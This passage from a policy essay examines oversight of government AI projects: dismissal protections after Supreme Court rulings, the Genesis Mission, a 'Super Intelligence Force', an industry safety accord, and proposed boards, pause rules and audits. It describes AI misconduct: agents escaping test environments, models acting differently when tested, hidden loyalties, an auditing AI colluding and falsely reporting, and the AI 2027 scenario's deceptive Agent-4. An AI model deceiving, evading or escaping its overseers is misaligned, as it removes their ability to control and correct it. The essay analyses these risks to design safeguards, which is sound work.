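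The majority based the exception on history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control. The president appointed only five of the second bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. The founders believed that even a suspicion of political interference would damage confidence in the currency. The Federal Reserve also has protections that do not depend on the dismissal rule. It sets its own budget without Congress, and representatives of its privately owned regional banks vote on interest rates alongside the governors.

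A footnote limits how far Congress could use the exception. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve with its present structure and powers, but did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy. If Congress gave the Federal Reserve authority over AI, the governors' protection from dismissal might not extend to that work.

Justices on both sides of the FTC case found the exception for the Federal Reserve hard to defend. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks were corporations with no power to regulate anyone, unlike the modern board. Justice Sotomayor wanted the Federal Reserve to keep its protection, but saw no reason why only monetary policy should qualify.

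Their criticism is persuasive. The most practical reason for the exception came from Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who argued that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a good reason to protect the Federal Reserve and any other agency whose misuse could be catastrophic. But the majority's historical test excludes other agencies like that unless they have a counterpart from the founding era, and it would be hard to find one for an agency that oversees AI.

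### Two watchdogs dismissed in 2025

Inspectors general work inside government departments, where they audit spending, investigate wrongdoing and report to the department's head and Congress. They can be valuable even in secret agencies, as the CIA's inspector general was in the dispute over the Senate committee's computers.

The law has never given inspectors general for-cause protection. It relies on publicity instead, requiring the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before dismissing one and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email with immediate effect, citing changing priorities.

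Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025, District Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she did not reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send Congress the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified records. It has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked an adequate legal basis, and Congress ended the program in that form the following year.

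President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. One seat was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three for a quorum. That member and the staff could continue some work, but the board could no longer issue reports or open new investigations in its own name, even though the president had not abolished it or cut its budget.

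Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. The board's statute has no clause requiring cause for dismissal, although in 2007 Congress deleted a line under which members served at the president's pleasure. In May 2025 District Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's purpose and structure implied protection from dismissal without cause, and ordered the two members reinstated. An appeals court suspended his order that July. The ruling against the FTC weakened the members' case, but they could still argue that the board has no executive power because it mainly reviews and reports.

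### What Congress can still use

Congress could put an oversight body in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The president appoints the head of that office, the comptroller general, to a single 15-year term but cannot dismiss him. Only Congress can, by impeachment or by a joint resolution that states a cause. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), however, the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the laws. The comptroller general could probably audit an AI project, but the law could not require his approval before the project acted. He might also have difficulty getting information. In 2002 a judge dismissed the comptroller general's lawsuit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that he lacked standing.

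The boundary of the legislative branch is also in dispute. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court let the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. The Court did not rule on whether the dismissal was lawful.

Federal judges have the strongest protection against dismissal, since they serve for life and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Congress could require officials to get a judge's approval before using an AI model for surveillance, much as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps. But judges can decide only the cases that come before them, and for years after 2001 the White House bypassed that court by acting without seeking its approval. Judges also cannot run a program or supervise its daily work. Congress has sometimes let courts appoint other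 officials, such as the independent counsels who investigated presidents, but after the FTC ruling it is unclear whether Congress can protect such officials from dismissal.

Protection from dismissal is more likely to survive in court if a board only advises or reports than if it gives orders. The majority in the FTC case accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. It did not decide whether such a body could keep its protection inside the executive branch. However, a reporting board cannot stop anything by itself, and a president can leave it with little to report by withholding documents.

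A notice requirement gives Congress and the press time to react before a dismissed official loses access to the evidence. The experience of the inspectors general suggests that a new law should also state that the official stays in office, with full access, until the notice period ends. If the president has a constitutional right to dismiss officials at will, the administration could still challenge such a law by arguing that even a 30-day delay infringes that right.

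Setting expiration dates for a project's funding and legal authority would partly solve the problem Gorsuch described. If the authority ended every year unless Congress renewed it, either chamber could end it by refusing to renew it, and the president would have nothing to veto. Officials might get around the limit by using other funds. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court let Trump spend redirected military money on a border wall while lawsuits over it continued. Cutting off the money would also halt the whole project, including its safety work, and few legislators would want to do that if a rival country were close behind.

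Senate confirmation makes it harder for the president to replace an official who objects with one who will not, provided the Senate is willing to resist. But it does not stop the president from dismissing the objector. For many posts held by one person, the president can also install an acting official for months without a Senate vote.

Confirmation works better when combined with voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum before a board acts, or a supermajority large enough to include someone from the minority party. The effect depends on whether officials need the board's approval to proceed. When the privacy board lost its quorum, surveillance continued and only the oversight stopped. If approval were required, firing the board's members would block the president's own plans until the Senate confirmed replacements. But a vacancy or a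 stubborn member could also block something urgent and harmless. The Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies make decisions, but it might see a rule written to give one board a veto over the president as an attempt to revive the executive council that the founders rejected.

### South Africa's constitutional watchdogs

Americans could put stronger protection in the Constitution, but an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. South Africa's constitution has included such protection since its adoption in 1996. It guarantees the independence of several watchdogs and forbids any part of the state to interfere with them. One of them, the Public Protector, investigates misconduct in government. The president appoints the Public Protector for a single seven-year term, on the recommendation of 60 percent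 of the National Assembly. The Public Protector can be dismissed only if a committee finds misconduct, incapacity or incompetence and two-thirds of the Assembly then vote for removal.

The arrangement was tested in 2014, when the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had unduly benefited from state spending on his private home and told him to repay part of the money. Zuma refused, and the Assembly, where his party had a majority, voted to absolve him. But he could not dismiss her. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that her instructions were binding unless a court set them aside, and Zuma repaid 7.8 million rand.

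Courts overturned several reports by her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, and in September 2023 the Assembly removed her by 318 votes to 34. An independent official can therefore still be removed for doing her job badly, but the procedure also leaves room for abuse, because the president may suspend the Public Protector once the Assembly has begun proceedings. President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, days after she had begun investigating a theft of cash from his farm. A lower court found the suspension tainted by the appearance of bias, but the Constitutional Court upheld it, and she never returned to the post.

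## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has set up two bodies to lead the US government's own work on AI, and neither came with a watchdog he cannot dismiss. The Genesis Mission is a research program in the Energy Department. The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials who coordinate AI policy. Neither is assigned to build a frontier model, but they combine much of the computing power, secrecy and authority that a state-run project would need.

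### What the Energy Department is building

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but gives it the narrower purpose of speeding up scientific research with AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the energy secretary must combine the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one system and create a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory carries it out, and the AI system uses the results to choose the next one.

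The energy secretary runs the platform and can appoint someone to manage it day to day. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. According to a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, 15 agencies participate.

The secretary must report to the president once a year, through the science adviser and the budget director. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. It must cover the platform's operational status and capabilities, how much researchers are using it, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers the mission needs. The order does not require the secretary to include objections to decisions in the report or to send it to Congress.

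The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained for a particular field of science, such as biology or materials. It does not direct the department to train a general-purpose frontier model. But the platform's computers must support large-scale training, and a month before the order the department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for its Argonne laboratory. In July 2025 Congress gave the department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a president wanted a government frontier project, the Energy Department would be an obvious place to put it.

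The department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of building nuclear weapons. Five commissioners ran the commission, but the department has a single secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Genesis Mission is still subject to the department's ordinary oversight. The Senate confirms the secretary, an inspector general can investigate, and the committees that approve the department's budget can demand answers. This oversight does not depend on the order, so a later order could not easily remove it.

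### The Super Intelligence Force

The Force's name can mislead because "super intelligence" here covers any AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the two terms have the same legal meaning. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

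Trump announced the Force on social media on 4 October. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes all four as its leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Three days before the announcement, Trump told the news site Axios that he would soon name a single AI czar.

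The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It has 120 days to produce a report, so the report is due at the start of February 2027. Stan points out that the Force has no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. In mid-October, the home page of the government's AI website featured the Genesis Mission but did not mention the Force.

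The Force has no money or legal powers, but its members keep the powers of their own offices. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Michael helps decide which technology the Pentagon develops and buys. Kupor's office wrote the 2026 rule that made tens of thousands of civil servants easier to dismiss. Ferguson has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The Force is supposed to work with two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ferguson could drop the case as a favor or pursue it as a threat, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from an honest judgment. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, the president can also dismiss him over a decision the president dislikes.

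There is no evidence that anyone has used the Force to pressure a company, but if someone did, the public might not find out. Federal law normally requires open meetings when a group that includes outsiders advises the president, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, an appeals court held that outsiders who attend such a group's meetings do not count as members unless they have a vote or a veto. Company executives could therefore probably help the Force write its report without public minutes. Congress can question Clayton, but Wiles is one of the president's closest White House aides, and presidents of both parties have claimed that such aides do not have to testify.

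### What the companies agreed to

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

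1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

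The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements for now, but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "self-policing". Vance also favored working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

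The accord's controls are sensible. They resemble the way large companies check their accounts, and the outside auditor matters most because company leaders can overrule their own staff. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent auditor and board committee would have given those employees someone else to tell. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor too.

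The accord does little to prevent capture by officials. An audit of a model's alignment might uncover a hidden loyalty, but the specific risks it lists are hacking and weapons, not obedience to one person. The auditors report to the company's board, not to Congress. Trump also signed the accord, but its four layers apply to companies, so they would not cover a model that the Energy Department trained for itself.

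An earlier executive order, from June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order (Federal Register, 2026) assigns its section on deploying frontier models to the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director.

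Early access has a good defensive purpose, since a model that can find weaknesses in software can help the software's owners repair them before criminals get the same tool. But it also gives a few officials, including some at the government's main hacking agency, a month with capabilities that most of the world lacks. This is a mild version of the exclusive access in Forethought's scenarios, and it is less dangerous because companies can decline, the period is short, and infrastructure operators get the models too. A secret extension or a version without safeguards would be much more worrying.

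### Four questions for both bodies

| Question | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before something dangerous happens? | The order requires no second approval | No published rule |
| Who hears about decisions? | The president, in a yearly report that goes through two of his advisers | The president and his chief of staff |
| Who can dismiss people who say no? | The president can dismiss the secretary and the science adviser | The president can dismiss all four leaders |
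| What happened when a leader tested the arrangement? | No known test | No known test |

On accountability, the documents that set up the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force are clear only about who is told of decisions, which in both cases is the president. The president's power to dismiss comes from general law. Neither body has a written rule requiring anyone's consent before it starts a training run, copies model weights or changes whose instructions a model follows.

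The Force lacks the safeguards of a nuclear arsenal partly because it coordinates companies and does not run a frontier project itself. Companies still decide what to train, how their models behave and who can use them, so the Force has no training runs to approve or weights to guard, and it would be unfair to criticize it for lacking those safeguards. The Genesis Mission is closer to needing them because it trains models on government computers, though a specialized model of new materials would be of little use in a coup.

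The gap would matter if the government's role changed, which could happen quickly. The president could give either body new tasks by executive order, and the Defense Production Act already lets him put government orders ahead of a company's other work. Congress would need much longer to write rules for such a project, and the president could veto them. Legislators are also far from agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on AI, according to Duball.

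### Public shareholdings

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake, ten times the share that OpenAI's Sam Altman floated. Some Republicans, including Trump, have also shown interest in the idea. Supporters can argue that the public should share in the profits of a technology that may replace much of its work. A stake might also give the government a say in how companies use their models, but its influence would depend less on the size of the stake than on who votes the shares.

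Trump's administration has tried two very different arrangements in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board, and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. The share is financially insignificant, but its holder can veto moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and some plant closures. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump or someone he chooses while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterward.

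A golden share in an AI company could work the same way. If it covered the release or use of models, one person could block a release alone. That would help restrain a reckless company, but the charter would need to specify who could overrule the holder. A 50 percent stake with ordinary voting rights would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since the official who voted the shares could have decisive influence over who sat on the board. Non-voting shares would give the public the money but leave the existing owners in control.

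The government has separated ownership from political control before. During the financial crisis it acquired nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG, and in January 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the shares in a trust, where three trustees voted them on the Treasury's behalf. Similar trustees could oversee a public stake in AI companies, but they would restrain a president only if he could not easily replace them. The 2026 dismissal rulings leave it unclear whether Congress could guarantee that.

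Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. If the Treasury owned half of a company, stopping a dangerous training run would reduce the value of the government's investment. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no shares in the nuclear industry, but it still paid less attention to reactor safety because it wanted the industry to grow. A government that depended on AI profits might find it even harder to listen to a critical inspector.

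Full nationalization would settle who owned the companies, but without new checks it would make them easier for a president to capture. Forethought's doubts about leaving such power to a company still apply, but a private company's chief executive can refuse an improper request and challenge the government in court, and the president cannot simply appoint a replacement. After nationalization, the person in that job would probably be an official whom the president could dismiss.

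### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is almost the opposite of buying shares. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

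A ban that worked would be the surest protection against capture, because nobody can seize a system that does not exist. The new department would also have the legal basis that the Force lacks. But the president can dismiss the head of an ordinary department, and federal prosecutors also work for the president. If a president secretly ordered a government laboratory to build a forbidden system, the people responsible for enforcing the ban would be his subordinates. Even so, a ban that covered federal laboratories would help an engineer who wanted to refuse, because the order would be plainly illegal, while a missile crew usually could not say the same of an order to launch.

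## Proposed safeguards for a single US government AGI project

In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the US government race to build AGI, but assigned nobody to oversee the effort. Researchers have since drafted approval rules, which the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force lack. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on dismissal weaken several of these drafts, most of which predate the rulings.

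The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to direct the defense secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders.

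The commission may have meant to leave oversight for Congress to design. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that it also gave no specific investment strategies. But in the same list it asked for a law requiring officials to tell congressional committees within 30 days about certain export licenses, so it had thought about reporting to Congress on a much smaller matter. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, also found the United States ahead of China in AI models and total computing power, so the country was not too far behind to make time for oversight.

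### A board, an audit team and the right to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers a much fuller design. She assumes that the government has already gathered AGI development into one project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. Because she does not say how many experts she interviewed, the design rests more on the precedents she cites from nuclear regulation, aviation and car factories. It has seven features:

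1. Rules that make technical staff report dangerous capabilities, and a channel for dissent.
2. Rules for pausing a training run.
3. A board that must approve the most important steps.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates risk.
5. A division that tracks rival countries and plans for crises.
6. A research project on ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan for using AI systems as researchers, with limits on their authority.

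In her organization chart, the technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the project's leadership (the board and a few executive branch officials), the audit team and the risk team. Congress does not receive these reports. If the project were a defense contract, Congress might learn something from the findings it receives twice a year from the Pentagon inspector general.

Congress would create the board and give it binding authority. Civilians would lead it, and its members would be technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. That board has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Energy Department must respond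 to the nuclear board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board, by contrast, could forbid a training run, which would make it more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

She would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful. It could halt a model's development, for example, but not decide how to negotiate with China afterward.

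### One training run, from plan to use

Suppose the technical teams want to train a model with four times the effective compute of the last one. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Before they start, they must give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run would not create an unacceptable risk. Nuclear regulators expect something similar from reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once every 10,000 years. The risk team separately estimates the probability of each kind of catastrophe, while the audit team checks whether everyone has followed the safety rules. The run can begin only if a supermajority of the board approves.

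If an engineer notices the model trying to break out of its test environment a week into training, they can have the run stopped at once by telling one designated person. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If those teams find the threat credible, the board and a senior executive official learn of it within several more hours. Unless someone resolves the problem first, the board decides whether to resume training, which also takes a supermajority.

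An urgent warning could also go straight to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

The board votes again after the first stage of training, before the teams refine the model. It votes a third time before staff can use the model for research, and again each time before the model gets access to new systems or data. The president can stop a run at any time, but only through the same designated person, because the data center has no outside connection for a remote switch.

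If any engineer can halt the project, one who opposes it or works for a rival could sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, which would protect better against saboteurs but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

Less urgent disagreements, such as an engineer's complaint that the tests are careless, would go through the dissent channel. The proposed process, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would have to resolve the dispute. Three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the engineer's chain of command, would review the complaint, and the engineer could appeal. A surrogate could argue the complaint so that the engineer stayed anonymous, which matters because some agencies have punished staff for using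 such channels, even where the rules forbid retaliation.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If the board applied the rules strictly, it would therefore probably have to pause the project. A president who believed China was close behind would then have a strong reason to get rid of the board.

### Who controls the board

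The appointment rules would give the board some independence at first. The proposal does not define a supermajority, but if it meant two-thirds, four of five members would have to approve a run, including at least one from outside the president's party. A three-fifths rule would be no stricter than a simple majority, since both require three of five votes.

Hastings-Woodhouse published her design nine months before the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC's commissioners. Approving or forbidding the government's own training runs looks like executive work, so the president could probably now dismiss the board's members at will. If two of the five members voted against a run and the president fired them, the board's veto would depend on how the law counts votes. If approval takes four votes regardless of vacancies, the remaining three members could not approve anything until the Senate confirmed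 a replacement. If it takes two-thirds of the members then in office, those three could approve the run the same day.

Congress could close this gap by writing the number four into the law. That would discourage a president who needs to act quickly from dismissing board members, but not one who has the Senate's support. The Supreme Court might still object to a board that can veto the president's decisions.

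The choice of experts would also cause disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse would look in places such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the nonprofit METR for people who understand catastrophic risks. She has good reason not to accept just any AI researcher, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. But familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how dangerous the experts thought AI was, so choosing members this way would probably favor one side of the debate. A president could use that to argue that the board was biased.

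Her auditors would be no safer from dismissal. One option she suggests is a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The president could dismiss that official too, after giving Congress the notice required by law, which President Trump did not do when he fired inspectors general in January 2025.

Overseers outside the executive branch would be harder to remove. In their 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that any centralized project should answer to several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from 2026, adds that the Government Accountability Office should get better at auditing AI in national security agencies. The president cannot dismiss the office's head. But these bodies would mostly investigate and report, so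 they could not replace the board's veto.

### What the overseers could see

The board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. Even with this generous access, much of what it judged would come from the technical teams, who write the safety cases. Models can also behave well during tests and differently afterward, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants the audit team to try to make the project's safety methods fail. She warns that if AI systems doing research made development thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review the work, so she would set a hard limit on the acceleration.

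The larger gap is that the board might not look for concentrated power. Hastings-Woodhouse puts that danger outside the scope of her paper, though she suggests in passing that the project might tolerate a higher risk of it than of irreversible loss of control over a model. The board could therefore approve, at every vote, a model that stayed under control and obeyed one official.

Davidson and his coauthors concentrate on the danger that someone will plant a hidden loyalty in the model. They call for "alignment audits", which check whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought would give the auditors the model's internal workings, the training data, the code that produced the data, and the history of changes to that code. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code, so that one person could not plant a loyalty alone. The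 project would also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ended and store it in several places. If anyone altered the model later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training, because it would be computed from the already corrupted model.

In a single national project, the auditors might have to rely on the project's own AI. That AI could have the same hidden loyalty as the system being audited and falsely tell the board that it found no problems.

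Sharing the models would help overseers keep up with the people they oversee. Forethought would share capabilities according to how dangerous they are. Hacking tools would go first to people protecting critical systems, under close monitoring. Models that excel at AI research would go to employees and auditors, so that no one could give a model loyalties too sophisticated for others to detect. Models skilled in political strategy should normally be public. If they had to stay secret, legislators from every major party should have the same level of access as the head of state. Wider access gives spies more targets, so Forethought would give few people access to military capabilities and have several government bodies supervise their use.

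The 2026 proposals would also require the government to log all its use of AI after the project delivers it, and to keep the logs as federal records. Software would search the logs for suspicious behavior and alert a congressional committee or a court similar to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Companies cannot easily do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

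Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. A president's conversation with a general might leave no record, but an instruction to a model would leave one. This depends on the written reasoning being honest and the logs being complete. Congress would have reason to keep its own copy of the logs, since the CIA once removed documents from a network that Senate investigators were using.

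### If the president ignores a refusal

The president might order a run that the board had forbidden. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes no remedy, but engineers would at least know that the order was illegal, because the board's authority would be binding.

Engineers who wanted to report an order for an illegal run would need better protection. The law already protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove when experts dispute an AI model's risks, and mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought wants people in national security jobs to be free to talk to Congress, which would let an engineer report the order to someone the president could not dismiss.

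Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the division that tracks foreign rivals, perhaps an office in the Pentagon, prepare responses to five crises, including the theft of model weights and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. The plans would be as specific as those the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. For a coup attempt, they might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

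Such a plan would help against a rogue director like Nathan Reeves in Forethought's story. It would do little against a president, who commands the Pentagon and could be the only person authorized to activate the plan. It might fail even against Reeves if the project had already supplied the military's robots.

Davidson and his coauthors also propose that developers train some of the AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, evade the project's security or insert a hidden loyalty. No one would command enough military AI to seize power alone. Orders to large groups of military AI systems would have to pass through several human officers or would need approval from several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto them.

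The 2026 proposals include a similar idea, "law-following AI". They cite South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, in which several commanders refused orders. AI systems in those posts that followed only their instructions would have carried out the orders.

This safeguard raises the problem of who decides what the rules mean when they are unclear. If the models follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people gain too much power. If the models defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If the models interpret the text for themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought does not settle on an answer and mainly recommends testing models and their rules on an enormous number of unusual cases. An oversight board poses the same danger as a committee, which is a good reason to let it refuse training runs but not give the models orders.

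Retraining could also remove a model's refusals. Technical staff routinely adjust models for legitimate research, and some adjustments create a version without safeguards. A leader who could order that work without anyone else's approval could obtain a model that follows instructions the original would refuse.

Forethought gives several reasons why these safeguards could help even if a powerful leader wanted to remove them. A leader would find some of them hard to remove alone, because a government cannot change the terms on which a company sells it AI unless the company agrees. Other officials would also resist losing their access to information. A safeguard that barely reduces productivity is hard to portray as a burden. Many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. People who do not yet know who will control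 the technology also have a reason to support limits now.

The point about contracts is the weakest for a project the government owns, since officials would be on both sides of the agreement. This may be one reason to prefer public-private partnerships over nationalization, as Forethought does. The argument about opportunity still applies, because a president who had to fire two board members, wait for the Senate and find engineers willing to break the law would have many chances to give up, and others would have time to notice.

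If the US government starts a single AGI project, Forethought expects it to design the project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. Forethought therefore wants someone to write a template in advance, with a board representing several interests, outside audits, oversight that works under secrecy, and legal powers that expire unless Congress renews them. So far the template only lists these parts, without voting rules or a method of appointment that anyone could test. Congress could attach some rules for government AI to the defense and intelligence bills it has to pass every year.

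### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, imagines a small oversight board under pressure. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the race to AGI. Its newest model, Agent-4, is helping to build its successor when researchers find signs that it is deceiving them. According to Knowt's study notes, also titled *AI 2027*, a leak to *The New York Times* in October 2027 causes a public backlash, Congress issues subpoenas, and government officials and company executives form an oversight committee. The committee must choose between pausing and staying ahead in the race.

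In one ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly makes its successor loyal to itself, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other, the company learns that Agent-4 has its own goals and shuts it down.

The committee resembles the boards in the real proposals but lacks several of their protections. It forms only after the dangerous model is at work, and some of its members run the company it is judging. Work also continues unless the committee votes to stop it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, after a pause, the burden would have been on those who wanted to resume, and with a two-thirds requirement, six votes out of ten would have been one too few.

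In the story, the members have ambiguous evidence of deception and a much clearer fear of losing to China. This problem is realistic, and a board of experts would feel the same pressure. But the story cannot show that a supermajority rule would save anyone, because the votes and their consequences are invented. It is presented as an attempt to predict events, not as a recommendation.

In early 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, wrote a sequel. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts instead with two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain, which the group thought was closer to the state of the industry at the time.

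### One supervised project or several competitors

Competition would provide some of the checks that a board might not. Forethought wants the military to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not give someone control of the whole army. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers to design their systems, or one developer could corrupt them all. A single national project would rule out this safeguard, because even if many contractors built the robots, they would all depend on the same developer's AI.

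Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, makes the general case for having several projects, which can expose one another's misconduct and must sell access to good models to stay in business. A single project could promise the same openness, but its leaders could abandon the promise without losing customers to a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan strong enough to stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks on it once it became very powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper does not fully answer this concern, since the authority of the board she proposes would still depend on officials obeying the law.

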